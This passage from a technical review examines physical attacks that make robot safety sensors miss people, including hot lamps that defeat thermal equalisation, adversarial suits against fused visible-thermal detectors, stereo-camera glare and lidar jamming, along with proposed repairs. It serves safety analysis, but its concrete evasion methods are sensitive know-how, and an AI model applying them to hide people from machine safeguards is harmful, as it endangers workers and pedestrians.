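Here α is a constant for the camera. On this scale, one very hot object compresses everything else towards black. Suppose α is 1 and raw values are proportional to temperature. In a scene that runs from 15 to 40 °C, clothing at 30 °C gets grey level 153 and a wall at 20 °C gets 51, a difference of 102 levels. If a lamp at 240 °C enters the view, the clothing drops to 17 and the wall to 6, a difference of only 11 levels, and the detector receives an almost uniform dark image.

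The laboratory measurements are consistent with this. A pedestrian's brightness fell by 91% with the lamp 2 m from the camera, and by 50% with the lamp 20 m away. The pedestrian's position made no difference, because the scale applies to the whole image.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues then tested the InfiRay T2S, FLIR Boson and XK-C130 cameras outdoors, each with three thermal detectors. In the night test, a pedestrian crossed at 5 to 12 m. Without the lamp, all three detectors found the pedestrian at least 96% of the time. With the lamp switched on 5 m from the camera, none of them found the pedestrian in any image from the T2S or the Boson. For the moving tests, the researchers mounted the cameras on a small ground robot and then on a car, and drove towards a person standing beside the lamp.

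| Test with the lamp on | T2S: missed | Boson: missed | XK-C130: missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing at night | 100% | 100% | 54% to 74% with the best detector |
| Robot at 5 km/h | 97% to 100% | 93% to 100% | 56% |
| Robot at 10 km/h | 94% to 100% | 90% to 100% | 48% |
| Car at 40 km/h | 93% to 100% | 100% | 43% to 78% |

Two of the three detectors ran at a threshold of 0.25, far below the 0.7 used in the coat experiment, so lowering the threshold would not have found many of the people they missed. The robot tests are also unusually close to the conditions of a machine sharing a floor with workers. The XK-C130 did better throughout, possibly because its maker uses a different equalisation method, but it still missed around half of the people in front of it, which makes it useless as a safeguard.

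For the Boson's crossing test, the researchers set the camera's plateau limit above anything the scene would reach, which forced the linear scale and imitated a scene with widely varied temperatures. The 100% result therefore shows what happens once the precondition holds, but not how often it would hold for a Boson with other settings.

The researchers estimated how common the precondition is in three public sets of thermal images used for vehicles and drones. At a plateau limit of 2,500 (the usual range is about 1,000 to 4,095), 19% of the scenes in one set, 35% in another and 61% in the third already met it. At 3,500, the shares were 32%, 56% and 70%. Not all of these scenes cause misses, because a very hot object must also appear, but the figures show that the camera's settings matter as much as the scene does.

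Changing the equalisation method does not easily fix the problem. The team simulated the lamp with two alternatives. With one that adjusts contrast region by region, detectors missed between 66% and 81% of pedestrians. With another that splits the image into a darker and a brighter half, they missed between 72% and 87%.

### People who are not there

The other two weaknesses in the study mostly make the detector report people who aren't there. One is in how the camera calibrates itself. A thermal sensor's pixel readings drift as the camera warms up, so cameras built for moving vehicles correct each pixel every few minutes, using an average of recent images. If a hot object stays in one part of the view, the average there becomes too high, and the camera subtracts too much from later images. After the object leaves, a dark patch in its shape remains until the next correction.

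When the researchers gave the lamp a human outline, the detectors identified the patches as pedestrians. With the robot moving at up to 10 km/h, these false detections occurred in at least 94.6% of images from the T2S, 81% from the XK-C130 and 61% from the Boson. The exposure did not need exact timing, since heat that ended ten seconds before or after a correction still left a mark.

The other weakness is reflection inside the lens. Heat from a strong source bounces between the lens surfaces and forms a fainter second image, or ghost, on the opposite side of the image centre. If the source is 100 pixels left of the centre and 40 above it, the ghost appears 100 pixels right and 40 below. In an ordinary camera, these reflections usually take the shape of the aperture, but in the thermal camera they kept the shape of the source. With a stationary Boson at night, the ghosts caused false person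 detections in 61% to 100% of images, depending on the detector and the distance. When the robot moved slowly, the rate fell to between 24% and 76%.

The researchers set the Boson's plateau limit low for the ghost tests and high for the pedestrian tests. No single limit removes both problems, because strong equalisation makes faint ghosts visible and weak equalisation makes the detector miss people.

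A false detection of a person stops the robot, which is safe in itself. But if operators respond to false stops by raising the confidence threshold, clothing attacks work better. The dark patches might also hide someone directly, if a real person walks into the part of the image where the camera subtracts too much. This follows from the mechanism, but Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested only whether the patches are detected as people.

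### The same lamp against fused detectors, and a repair

Bhupathiraju and colleagues also took paired colour and thermal street images and added the lamp's effect only to the thermal ones. They tested two visible-thermal detectors on these pairs. Both had scored an AP of at least 0.94 for pedestrians, on a scale from 0 to 1, before the effect was added. AP fell by 0.80 for an early-fusion version of Faster R-CNN and by 0.31 for DAMSDet, a mid-fusion detector that selects which image to rely on for each object.

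Both losses happened with unchanged colour images, so a separate colour detector under an OR rule would have found the same people as before. The researchers suspect that the fused networks relied on people being bright in the thermal image. Car detection, which depends less on this, lost only 0.10 and 0.18. Mid fusion performed much better than early fusion here, but the two networks differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence for a general rule.

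Their repair for equalisation finds the sharp spike that a very hot object produces in the pixel counts and leaves it out before setting the contrast, so the object no longer stretches the scale. In simulation, this cut the loss in mean average precision from 50% to 4%. In a physical test with a person standing beside the lamp, Faster R-CNN found the person in 96.3% of images at 20 m, 98.1% at 15 m and all of them at 10 and 5 m. The repair barely changed ordinary street images containing sunlight and other natural heat.

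The calibration repair stops updating a pixel whose correction keeps rising for too long. The ghost repair darkens the spot opposite any very hot area. Both worked in tests. People are too cool to trigger the ghost repair, but in principle it would darken a real person standing opposite a hot object along with the ghost. The tests used the same kind of lamp as the attacks, so they provide little evidence about an attacker who knows the repair and spreads the heat over a wider area or keeps it just below the cut-off. The repairs also have to run inside the camera or on its raw data, so a robot builder who buys a finished camera module may not be able to add them.

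### Halls with hot machinery

Hot objects can come into view without an attacker. Bhupathiraju and colleagues name sunlight, vehicle exhausts and engine parts as natural sources that can disturb calibration, and they expect large hot surfaces to have similar effects from further away than their 10 cm-wide lamp. They ran their tests on roads and open ground, not in a factory.

The following points about industrial sites are therefore inferences. A furnace door, a forging press or a length of uninsulated steam pipe can be as hot as the lamp and far larger. If such a surface comes into view while the camera is using a linear scale, everyone in the image should darken, including people far from the heat. If a robot's camera calibrates while the robot is waiting beside an oven, a dark patch could remain in the image for several minutes, even after the robot moves to the next aisle. A hall at 30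 °C or more would make an insulating coat less effective, but it would also reduce the natural contrast between people and the walls behind them.

How often a hot object in view causes a missed person depends on the camera. One that discards extreme values or maps a fixed range of temperatures to its grey levels should suffer much less than one that scales to the hottest pixel, but it is not always clear from the data sheet which method a camera uses. A buyer can run an inexpensive test by having someone walk past at several distances, with the camera at the settings it will have in service, and comparing the misses with the hot machine in view and out of view. A camera tested only in a cool hall could detect everyone there and still miss people when a furnace door is open.

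## Can one outfit or patch defeat a detector that combines visible and thermal images?

A printed pattern can make a colour detector miss someone, and cold or warm material can do the same to a thermal detector. *Multispectral Invisible Coating* (Kim, Yu and Ro, 2023) compared attacks on one or both images used by a mid-fusion detector, which had an average precision (AP) of 94.4% on surveillance images of pedestrians. A patch optimised only for the colour image lowered AP by 11.2 points, and one optimised only for the thermal image lowered it by 13.5. A patch optimised for both lowered it by 82.3 points, more than three times the sum of the separate losses. On driving images, the losses were 7.4, 11.6 and 56.8 points respectively.

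This fused detector made good use of the image the attacker had left unchanged, but its protection depended on the attacker being unable to change both images at once.

### Why one surface can carry two patterns

Indoors at least, a designer can print any colour on cloth without disturbing a heat pattern. The reverse does not hold, because materials that change the heat image also have a colour of their own. Metal film looks cold to a thermal camera and silvery to a colour camera, and nobody can print on it without altering one or the other. In the clothing study by Zhu and colleagues, each spot on the garment is one of two things:

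- printed fabric, with any colour the designer likes and the heat of the body underneath
- metal film, with a fixed colour and a fixed, low heat value

Any area covered with film for the heat pattern therefore can't be used for the colour pattern. One earlier attempt combined small light bulbs with printed paper. Another, the Multispectral Adversarial Patch (MAP) from 2022, put a printed patch beside a patch of metals and sandpaper, which doubled the area. At the same overall size, MAP lowered AP by 30.6 points, compared with 82.3 for the later patch by Kim and colleagues. MAP had to be twice as wide and twice as high to lower AP by 80.9 points.

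Kim and colleagues laid transparent, low-emissivity window film over the print. The film lets about 70% of visible light through, so the visible and thermal patterns can occupy the same place, though the print looks duller. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) instead optimised the outline of their unified patch, which is made of heat-blocking material so that a single shape shows up in both images.

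According to Zhu and colleagues, flat patches like the bulb board, MAP and the unified patch work only within a narrow range of viewing angles, such as 30° to either side of straight ahead, but a mobile robot often sees people from the side or from behind. Kim and colleagues made their coating into a full suit and filmed a person wearing it, turning in front of the camera at 6.5 m and standing at distances between 6 and 12 m. They tested the suit on only one detector, so their results don't show whether other ways of combining the images would do better against it.

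### A suit tested on four designs

Zhu and colleagues presented their study at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. They built 3D models of a body and its clothes that held both colour and heat, so that a computer could render the wearer from every side. They optimised a shirt and trousers against each of four targets separately. The first three were an early-fusion, a mid-fusion and a late-fusion detector from the work by Chen and colleagues described earlier. The fourth was a pair of YOLOv11 detectors, one for colour and one for heat, running independently.

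In simulation, they placed the rendered wearer in 500 pairs of street images, at 2.5 to 20 m and from all angles. For the physical test, they had the clothes made. Five volunteers, in groups of two to four, wore the suit, ordinary clothes or a suit with a random pattern, or held a unified patch. A phone and a thermal camera filmed them together, indoors and outdoors, from morning to nightfall, at 2 to 15 m. The 116 videos gave 5,220 image pairs. The table gives the percentage of people each detector missed at a threshold of 0.6.

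| Test | Early fusion | Mid fusion | Late fusion | Colour detector | Thermal detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, ordinary clothes | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Simulated, random pattern | 15.6 | 12.0 | 3.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Simulated, optimised suit | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 99.4 |
| Filmed, ordinary clothes | 15.2 | 19.6 | 15.3 | 9.4 | 11.6 |
| Filmed, random pattern | 15.6 | 21.5 | 15.3 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
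| Filmed, unified patch | 33.4 | 33.3 | 27.6 | 21.0 | 22.2 |
| Filmed, optimised suit | 73.5 | 76.5 | 79.2 | 61.2 | 64.4 |

The optimised suit averaged 99.6% in simulation and 71.0% on film. The simulation was too easy for both the suit and the detectors. In simulation, the detectors hardly ever missed people in ordinary clothes, but on film they missed 9% to 20% of them.

Some of the people missed in the suit would therefore have been missed anyway. Assuming that everyone missed in ordinary clothes would also be missed in the suit, the suit hid about 69% of the people that the early-fusion detector would otherwise have found. The share was 71% for mid fusion, 75% for late fusion, 57% for the colour detector and 60% for the thermal one.

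The random-pattern suit, the most useful control here, made almost no difference when filmed, so nearly all of the effect came from the arrangement of colour and film. By contrast, in the thermal tests of the insulated coat, patches in random positions alone added about 19 percentage points indoors.

Images taken one second apart show the same volunteer in much the same position, so the 5,220 images are closer to 116 short films of five people than to thousands of separate trials. A robot also takes many images as it approaches someone, and detecting the person in one of them may be enough to make it stop. If misses were independent, the early-fusion detector would miss the wearer in five consecutive images only 21% of the time. They are surely not independent, because the pattern stays the same and the angle changes slowly, so single-image miss rates cannot show how long a wearer stays undetected.

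All three fused detectors missed more wearers than either YOLOv11 detector alone. The late-fusion detector merges its scores with Bayes' rule, which may be part of the reason. If a wearer scores 0.65 in the colour image and 0.30 in the thermal image, the combined score is 0.44, so at a threshold of 0.6 the detector misses someone whom an OR rule would have reported. But the networks also differ in design, and YOLOv11 is newer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fusion.

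The separate detectors were also harder to attack with less specialised optimisation methods. Zhu and colleagues needed a method that optimises the printed colours and the choice between fabric and film together. Without its central step, simulated attack success dropped to between 67% and 88% on the fused detectors, but to 48% and 46% on the separate ones. A common alternative method reached 60% to 88% on the fused detectors and only 34% and 23% on the separate ones. A less skilled attacker would probably have had more trouble with the separate pair.

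### How many wearers would both separate detectors miss?

A robot with an OR rule fails only when both detectors miss the same person. For the filmed tests, the study's main text reports the separate miss rates, 61.2% and 64.4%, but not how often both detectors missed the same wearer. Under the limits derived earlier, that joint rate was between 25.6% and 61.2%. It would be 39.4% if the misses were independent.

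The true value could be higher or lower than that. Distance and awkward viewing angles can weaken both patterns at once, so the two detectors succeed and fail on the same images, which raises the joint figure. But film and print share limited space, so a view that shows mostly film may fool the thermal detector and leave the colour detector working, which would lower it.

Wherever the figure lies in the range, the suit raised joint misses by at least 16 percentage points, because the pair can have missed at most 9.4% of people in ordinary clothes. Even at the upper limit of 61.2%, the pair under an OR rule would have missed fewer wearers than any of the fused detectors, which missed 73.5% to 79.2%. Under an AND rule, the same pair would have missed between 64.4% and 100%.

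For simulated wearers, the study does give one figure for the pair of detectors, 98.4%, but doesn't define it. Separately, the detectors missed 98.8% and 99.4% of wearers. The share missed by both is therefore between 98.2% and 98.8%, and the share missed by at least one is 99.4% or more, so 98.4% fits only the share missed by both. The transfer results use the same measure, so they also give the share missed by both detectors.

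### Does a suit made for one detector work on another?

Zhu and colleagues optimised one pattern for each of the four designs, then tested it on the other three and on four detectors not used in any optimisation. The last column gives results for a pattern optimised against all four designs at once by lowering a weighted sum of their scores. All figures are simulated success rates in per cent.

| Detector tested | Pattern for early fusion | Pattern for mid fusion | Pattern for late fusion | Pattern for YOLOv11 pair | Pattern for all four |
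|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 100.0 | 81.8 | 92.8 | 61.0 | 99.8 |
| Mid fusion | 99.0 | 100.0 | 94.6 | 86.4 | 100.0 |
| Late fusion | 11.2 | 39.0 | 99.8 | 38.2 | 99.4 |
| YOLOv11 pair | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 98.4 | 96.2 |
| Unseen early (RPN-E) | 95.4 | 92.4 | 91.2 | 87.0 | 94.8 |
| Unseen mid (AR-CNN) | 67.8 | 64.4 | 71.2 | 42.0 | 76.4 |
| Unseen late (RPN-L) | 96.2 | 92.1 | 97.0 | 78.6 | 97.4 |
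| Unseen pair (D-DETR) | 48.6 | 70.6 | 91.8 | 70.4 | 99.0 |

The four original designs transferred inconsistently. Six of the twelve attempts reached 39% or less, and the other six reached 61% or more. The attempts that almost completely failed, at 0.4% to 1.0%, were all against the YOLOv11 pair. If the figures count people missed by both detectors, as the 98.4% implies, one of the two may have missed many wearers while the other found nearly everyone, which is enough for detection under an OR rule.

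Two separate detectors do not always resist borrowed patterns. The same patterns succeeded 49% to 92% of the time on the other separate pair, which uses an older type of network called Deformable DETR. The good result for YOLOv11 may be due more to the network itself than to keeping the detectors separate.

The pattern made against all four designs succeeded 76% to 99% of the time on detectors it had never been optimised on, at most about seven points more on any of them than the late-fusion pattern, which reached 71% to 97%. The large improvement, from under 1% to 96.2%, was on the YOLOv11 pair, which was part of the optimisation. The experiment does not show that a combined pattern can defeat a separate pair of modern detectors that the attacker has never had access to. These results are also for rendered people, and on film even the suits made for the detector under test lost almost 30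 points.

### Eight defences and one threshold

The suit still succeeded at least 70% of the time against each of the eight defences Zhu and colleagues tried. These were adversarial training, four methods that process the image before it reaches the detector (smoothing it, reducing its colour levels, compressing it or masking some of its pixels), and three recent methods for finding or countering adversarial patches.

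That single lower limit doesn't show which defence came closest. One plausible reason for the poor results is that most of these methods work best on a small, odd-looking area in a normal picture, while the suit covers most of the body and changes both the visible and thermal images. As with the thermal attacks, retraining with a larger share of attacked examples might help more, though it would make the detector somewhat less accurate on ordinary people.

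Misses at the 0.6 threshold include every wearer who scored 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5. A safety system could detect those people by using a lower threshold, but it would also make more false stops. Lowering the threshold can only reduce misses, so the miss rate with the same detectors would be at most 71.0%. How much it would fall depends on the scores, and the drop can be steep, as Yong and colleagues found for one thermal attack.

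The test also inflates the miss rate by counting a person as undetected when the predicted box doesn't overlap the true box enough. A robot that stops for any person in its path would still stop if the detector drew a box around only the wearer's legs.

### Patterns heated by sunlight

Long, Jiang and a partly different team avoided the conflict between print and film by letting the print produce the heat pattern. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CDUPatch*, start from the fact that dark colours absorb more sunlight than light ones. They model the temperature of a surface in the sun as

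T⁴ = αG / (εσ) + T₀⁴

where α is the share of sunlight the colour absorbs, G is the strength of the sunlight, ε is the emissivity, σ is the radiation constant and T₀ is the air temperature. All temperatures are absolute. The paper gives α as about 0.9 for black and 0.2 for white. With air at 20 °C, moderate sun of 500 watts per square metre and an emissivity of 0.95, the formula puts a black surface at 81 °C and a white one at 37 °C. It ignores cooling by the air, so real differences are smaller, but a thermal camera easily sees them.

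The researchers photographed printed colour charts with visible and thermal cameras and trained a small network to predict how bright each colour would look in the thermal image. They could then optimise the colours against both images at once. Their targets were vehicles rather than people, seen from drones and carrying printed boards on their roofs.

In a warehouse, G is close to zero, so the formula gives black and white the same temperature and the heat pattern disappears. The method might matter for robots in outdoor yards by day, but a shirt would be harder to control than a board on a car because it moves and the wearer's body warms it.

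The success rates also depend a good deal on who did the testing. For CDUPatch, one later comparison lists success rates of 57.5% to 73.2% across its detectors and image sets, and another lists 18.1% to 56.6%. The testers in the second comparison optimised the patch on one detector and used it on others too, which probably explains part of the difference.

### Patterns made of different materials

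The comparison with the higher figures comes from *MEC-Patch* (Huang, Nie and colleagues, 2026), which describes a patch made from pieces of different materials. The paper lists 26 industrial materials with their colour and emissivity. The useful ones look alike but radiate heat differently, such as dark-coated aluminium, with an emissivity of about 0.25, and dark ceramic, with about 0.85. A search based on simulated evolution chooses the material for each piece and the patch's shape and position.

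Huang and colleagues argue that such a pattern survives changes in the weather. Radiated power is proportional to εT⁴, so if everything warms up together, the ceramic still radiates 3.4 times as much as the aluminium. This leaves out the heat that the materials reflect from their surroundings. Including it changes the contrast between two materials at the same temperature to

difference = (ε₁ − ε₂) × σ × (T⁴ − T₀⁴)

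where T₀ is now the temperature of the surroundings. For surfaces at 30 °C in a hall at 20 °C, the simple version gives a contrast of 287 watts per square metre and the full version gives 36. In a hall at 30 °C the contrast is zero. Huang and colleagues do state that they assume an object warmer than its surroundings, with its own radiation dominating, and they had driving scenes in mind. Indoors, the assumption would often be poor.

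The patch succeeded in 64% to 86% of cases across five detectors and three image sets, compared with 31% to 52% for the unified patch. Its success rate averaged 56.5% in simulated scenes that ranged from snow to desert to a city at night. It was between 36% and 63% when the patch was optimised on one detector and tested on another. Success was reportedly also high at a detection threshold as low as 0.3, and the target's score was typically below 0.2, so a lower threshold would not have recovered many of the missed objects.

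On the drone images, the headline rate for the detector YOLOv5 may not be the share of targets missed in both the visible and thermal images. The headline rate is 77.7%, but a breakdown gives 64.2% for the visible image and 76.8% for the thermal one. If the headline rate and the breakdown come from the same images, the share missed in both cannot exceed 64.2%. An OR rule would then find more of the targets than the headline rate suggests.

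All of this took place in simulation, on vehicles. Wei and colleagues distinguish attacks carried out in the real world from "physically realizable" ones, tested only in a simulated scene. The distinction matters because the result for Zhu's suit dropped 30 points between simulation and film.

### A shirt that switches on

Real people wore the garment in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). It looks like a plain black T-shirt until the wearer turns on the heating inside it. At about 30 °C, the black dye becomes transparent and reveals a printed pattern, while the heated areas form a second pattern in the thermal image. The change takes up to 50 seconds. The shirt produces its own heat, so it does not need sunlight. A guard would have no reason to notice the wearer before the heating is on.

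Long and colleagues report over 80% success at a threshold of 0.5 in filmed scenes that included a lift, a shopping centre and a street. The shirt worked at viewing angles within 35° and at distances up to 30 m. Beyond that, the colour detector began to find the wearer again, but the thermal detector still did not.

The researchers chose the shape of the heated areas using a thermal detector, then chose the colours using a separate colour detector. They did not attack a fused network, so the result bears mainly on pairs of independent detectors. The 80% on film is somewhat surprising given the simulated rates. Across four types of detector, the colour pattern succeeded only 38% to 54% of the time on one set of images, and the heat pattern 80% to 89% on another. If those rates applied to the same people, an OR rule would miss at most 54% of them. Film results are usually worse than simulated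 ones, but here they were better. The researchers filmed only their ten most successful patterns, which may explain some of the difference. They don't give each camera's separate success rate on film, and we would need those rates to tell how often both failed on the same person.

### Moving a target in one image

Fusion depends on a person's colour and heat appearing in the same place. In *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026) exploit this with CamoShift, a method that combines a camouflaged patch with a small sideways shift of the target in the thermal image. The network then merges the target's colour features with thermal features of the background, and the target's thermal features with the colours of something else.

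The researchers made the shift by cutting the target out of the thermal image, filling in the background and pasting the target back a short distance away. They describe the shift as a model of mismatches that occur in moving scenes when two cameras differ in exposure time, frame rate or readout. They did not propose an object that would cause the shift in a real camera's image.

Mismatches of that size can easily happen by accident, so the experiment is partly a test of an ordinary fault. The shifts in the study were limited to 12, 24 or 48 pixels, depending on the size of the target. Suppose someone walks across a robot's path at 1.5 m per second, 5 m away, and the thermal image is a tenth of a second late. With a focal length of 600 pixels, the person's position in the thermal image will be 18 pixels away from their position in the colour image.

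Zhu, Ming and colleagues counted an attack as a success only if the detector reported nothing at either the original or the shifted position. Against YOLOv8 on images of vehicles taken from drones, the success rate was 93.7% by the usual measure and 78.4% by this stricter one. In about 15% of cases, then, the detector still found the target slightly to one side, and a robot would have stopped for it.

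By the strict measure, CamoShift succeeded 57% to 66% of the time against COMO, a fusion detector, on four sets of images. The lowest rate was on a set of low-light street scenes widely used for pedestrian detection, the closest of the four to the case of a person in front of a robot. COMO corrects for offsets between the visible and thermal images, and it missed fewer targets than the other two detectors on every set, even though the researchers had optimised the attack on COMO. C2Former also has an alignment step but missed 67% to 87% of targets, so alignment is not reliable protection.

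Patches transferred well between the three detectors, with success rates of 59% to 91%. Retraining on attacked images lowered the success rate against YOLOv8 from 78.4% to 52.1%, but two methods that filter the image or the network's features left it above 73%. With the threshold lowered to 0.3, the success rate against COMO on the drone images stayed above 56%.

The shift accounts for only part of this. Against COMO on the drone images, the camouflaged patch succeeded 44.2% of the time alone and 60.2% with the shift. The researchers did not report results for the shift without a patch, which would have shown how much an ordinary timing error alone degrades detection.

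Two separate detectors combined with an OR rule are much less exposed to this weakness, because a shift mostly just makes their reported position slightly wrong.

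## Can depth cameras and lidar be made to miss a person?

Depth cameras and lidar measure shape, so the clothing described so far should barely affect them. They can still miss a person in two ways. The sensor may return wrong distances or none at all, so the person doesn't appear in its data. Or the distances may be right, but the trained detector may not recognise the shape as a person.

Better training can help a detector that misreads good data, but it can do little about missing data. Missing distances are also easy to mistake for empty space. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (Kim and Kaur, 2024) notes that when a laser pulse does not return, a lidar treats the result as the absence of an object, even if a surface absorbed the pulse or let it through.

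### Wrong distances from depth cameras

In a timed-light camera, other light of the same wavelength adds to the signal and can shift the measured distance. Light that bounces off a shiny floor on its way to the camera arrives late, which makes a surface seem further away than it is. In a projected-pattern camera, strong sunlight or a second projector can drown out the dots or stripes and leave holes in the depth image.

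These weaknesses follow from how the cameras work, but they don't show how often a person detector would miss someone. The consequences depend largely on how the robot treats a hole in the depth image. If it treats the hole as unknown and slows down, the interference causes delays, but if it treats the hole as free space, it may drive into a person.

For stereo cameras, there is a worked-out attack. *DoubleStar* (2021) describes aiming two light sources at a stereo camera so that the glare misleads the matching between its two images. The software takes two different lights for the same spot and computes a false distance. By the stereo formula given earlier, if the lenses are a distance b apart and the lights are a distance d apart at a true distance z, the false distance is

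z × b / (b + d) or z × b / (b − d)

depending on which light dominates which lens. With lenses 10 cm apart and lights 5 cm apart at 6 m, the camera would report something at 4 m or at 12 m. The attack needs two light sources with a clear view of the lenses, but no access to the robot's software. Lens flare adds a bright orb on the opposite side of the image centre, much like the ghosts in thermal cameras.

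*DoubleStar* describes false obstacles, which would make a robot stop or swerve. Hiding a person would require making most of their body appear farther away than it is, and two small areas of glare may not be enough for that. A window or welding station in a stereo camera's view could cause similar depth errors by accident.

### A network that sees colour and depth together

Many robots feed a colour image and a depth image into one network. Zheng, Demetrio and colleagues (2023), in *Hardening RGB-D Object Recognition Systems against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, tested whether the depth image makes such a network harder to fool. Their network merges colour and depth features at several layers, a design called mid fusion. It names the object in a picture rather than finding people in a scene, and the test images showed only household objects such as balls and cereal boxes.

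Adding depth to colour improved accuracy when nobody was attacking. On one set of images, the network named 88.7% of objects correctly from colour alone, 82.0% from depth alone and 95.0% from both. On a second set, with cluttered scenes, the figures were 87.0%, 40.4% and 91.5%. Depth alone did poorly there because many objects, such as balls and oranges, have almost the same shape.

The researchers then used full knowledge of the network to make small changes to every pixel. Making small changes to the colour image alone reduced accuracy to zero, as did changing both images. Changes to the depth image alone had to be larger to have the same effect. The researchers also added patches to the colour image digitally, optimising a separate patch for each picture. The colour-and-depth network was almost as vulnerable to these patches as an ordinary colour network.

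To explain this, Zheng and colleagues measured how similar the outputs of different layers were. Neighbouring layers produced more similar outputs in the depth stream than in the colour stream. The researchers think there is less to learn from depth, so the network learns a smoother function, whose output changes less when the input changes slightly. They think colour leads to a more complicated function with more weak spots. This is plausible, but the measurements show only that similar layers and robustness occurred together. The comparison also understates how hard depth is to attack, because changing a depth image in the real world means changing the shape of an object.

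Their defence adds a check at the end of the network. For each class of object, it stores the average of the merged features over the training images. It rejects a new image if the features lie too far from the average for the class the network chose. The researchers set the limit so that the check would reject about 10% of unaltered images.

The check made accuracy fall more slowly as patches grew, even when the attacker optimised against it. It also worked better than adversarial training. But the researchers counted every rejected image as a success. Large patches also moved the features so close to the average for a wrong class that the check no longer detected the patches.

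A robot could stop whenever an image is rejected, which would make this a useful safeguard. But rejecting one ordinary image in ten would make the robot stop far too often, unless it waited for several rejections in a row. Person detectors pose a further problem because the network classifies a hidden person as background, which has no typical appearance from which to measure a distance.

### Laser light that hides the real echo

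Interference can directly change the distance a lidar measures, because the sensor can register any light of the right wavelength that arrives before the real echo as the echo. Light travels 30 cm in a billionth of a second and has to go out and back, so a false echo that arrives ten billionths of a second early puts the point 1.5 m too close.

In a jamming attack, another laser floods the lidar's receiver with rapid pulses. Yoshida, Sato and colleagues explain in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) that the lidar generally picks one of the strongest peaks in the light it receives, and the jamming pulses are usually stronger than the real echo. Each point keeps its correct direction but gets a random distance, so the points that outlined a person scatter along the lines of sight, some in front of the person and some far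 behind. In their simulations on two driving datasets, only about 3% of the points in the jammed area stayed within half a metre of their true position.

Other attacks try to remove points in only one direction. The attacker's device detects the lidar's pulses and fires when the lidar is scanning the target. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a study of malware inside lidars, points out that attacks with timed pulses need precise aiming and close synchronisation, which are hard to keep up against a moving platform. Jamming takes less skill, but it usually changes the density of points abruptly, and its effect ends when the interference stops.

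A warehouse robot can respond more safely than a car on a motorway when its point cloud turns to noise, because it can stop within a short distance and standing still is usually safe. But its software must recognise the noise as a fault, and an attack confined to one narrow direction may leave the rest of the point cloud looking normal.

Almost all the evidence comes from road vehicles. *Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles from a Systematic View* (2022) found that nearly all lidar attacks published up to that point targeted outdoor self-driving vehicles. The later lidar studies discussed here are also about driving.

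### Random timing and coded pulses

Older lidars fire on a fixed schedule, so an attacker can time a false echo to place a point at a chosen distance. Many newer sensors randomize the time between pulses. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) lists this feature for none of three Velodyne lidars from 2016 and 2017, but for five of six models from 2019 to 2021. One of the five is Intel's RealSense L515, an indoor sensor with a range of up to 9 m.

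Randomizing the timing of a lidar's pulses makes it harder for an attacker to create a convincing false object, because the false points scatter. It does little against jamming, in which the attacker sends so many pulses that some always arrive while the lidar is detecting echoes.

Other sensors give their pulses a recognisable pattern, called a fingerprint, and try to accept only echoes that match. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) notes that adapted versions of the jamming attack still work against lidars with timing fingerprints. The lidar chip it presents is meant to use only echoes of the sensor's own laser, and its settings change randomly with every shot. Its designers assume an attacker who knows how the defence works but cannot predict those settings, and who might, for example, want to erase a pedestrian. The approach still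 depends on the receiver picking out the real echo among stronger pulses.

According to Yoshida and colleagues, earlier research found that neither random pulse timing nor pulse fingerprints kept lidars from missing pedestrians on the road. Their defence uses data that lidars normally throw away. Before a lidar reports a distance, it records how the strength of the incoming light changes over time, and the real echo is often still visible in that record as a smaller peak.

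Many modern lidars also fire several lasers at once. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so it produces the same pattern of pulses in every receiver. Real echoes differ between receivers because each laser hits a different spot. A neural network uses such clues to label each peak as a real echo or an attack pulse, then removes the attack pulses.

The team trained the network only on simulated data and tested it on a real lidar they had developed with a manufacturer. Under jamming, three standard detectors found almost nothing. After the repair, the best detector recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles when the lidar was stationary and 73% when it was moving at up to 30.5 km/h. The vehicles were between about 3 and 59 m away.

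These are good results against a form of jamming whose effects had seemed impossible to repair afterwards, but the hardware test counted only vehicles. A person returns fewer laser points than a car, so recovery may be harder. The method also needs the raw light record, which most finished lidars do not provide. It ran at about 32 scans per second on a powerful desktop graphics card, which may not fit in a small battery-powered robot.

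### How much of a person has to disappear?

A lidar attack doesn't have to remove every point. You, Xu and Demetriou (2026, *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack*) studied which parts of an object a detector relies on most. They divided the view into wedges one degree wide and combined the results from thousands of scenes into a map of the important areas around a typical pedestrian or car. They then moved or removed the points in the most important wedges.

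On a widely used set of street scenes, disturbing three wedges hid 97% of pedestrians within 20 m. Two earlier methods, applied to the same number of wedges in the middle of the target, hid about 74%. At 10 m, three wedges together are 52 cm wide, roughly the width of a person. At 5 m they are 26 cm wide and leave part of the body untouched. The result is therefore most surprising for people close to the sensor, but the 97% figure combines them with people further away.

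The researchers ran all of these tests in software, on two older detectors, but they did consider aiming errors measured on real equipment. The error was about 35 cm from one scan to the next, or 2.5 to 4 degrees for an object 5 to 8 m away. They found that errors of this size barely weakened the attack at those distances, where they studied cars. For a pedestrian, an error of 3 degrees is as wide as the whole disturbed area, so the attack could miss most of the body. A real attacker would probably have to cover a wider area than the simulation suggests.

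In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer detectors, one of which also used a camera. They removed points from recorded driving scenes at rates that earlier researchers had measured with real lasers. The targets were vehicles.

| Width of the affected area | Points removed | Vehicles missed, best to worst detector |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 97% | 68% to 90% |
| 20° | 100% | 94% to 100% |
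| 40° | 98% | 79% to 97% |
| 60° | 90% | 50% to 77% |

These figures cover only scans in which the simulated attack worked. With real equipment, the attack sometimes fails because the device doesn't detect the lidar's pulse. The test also counted loosely drawn boxes as misses.

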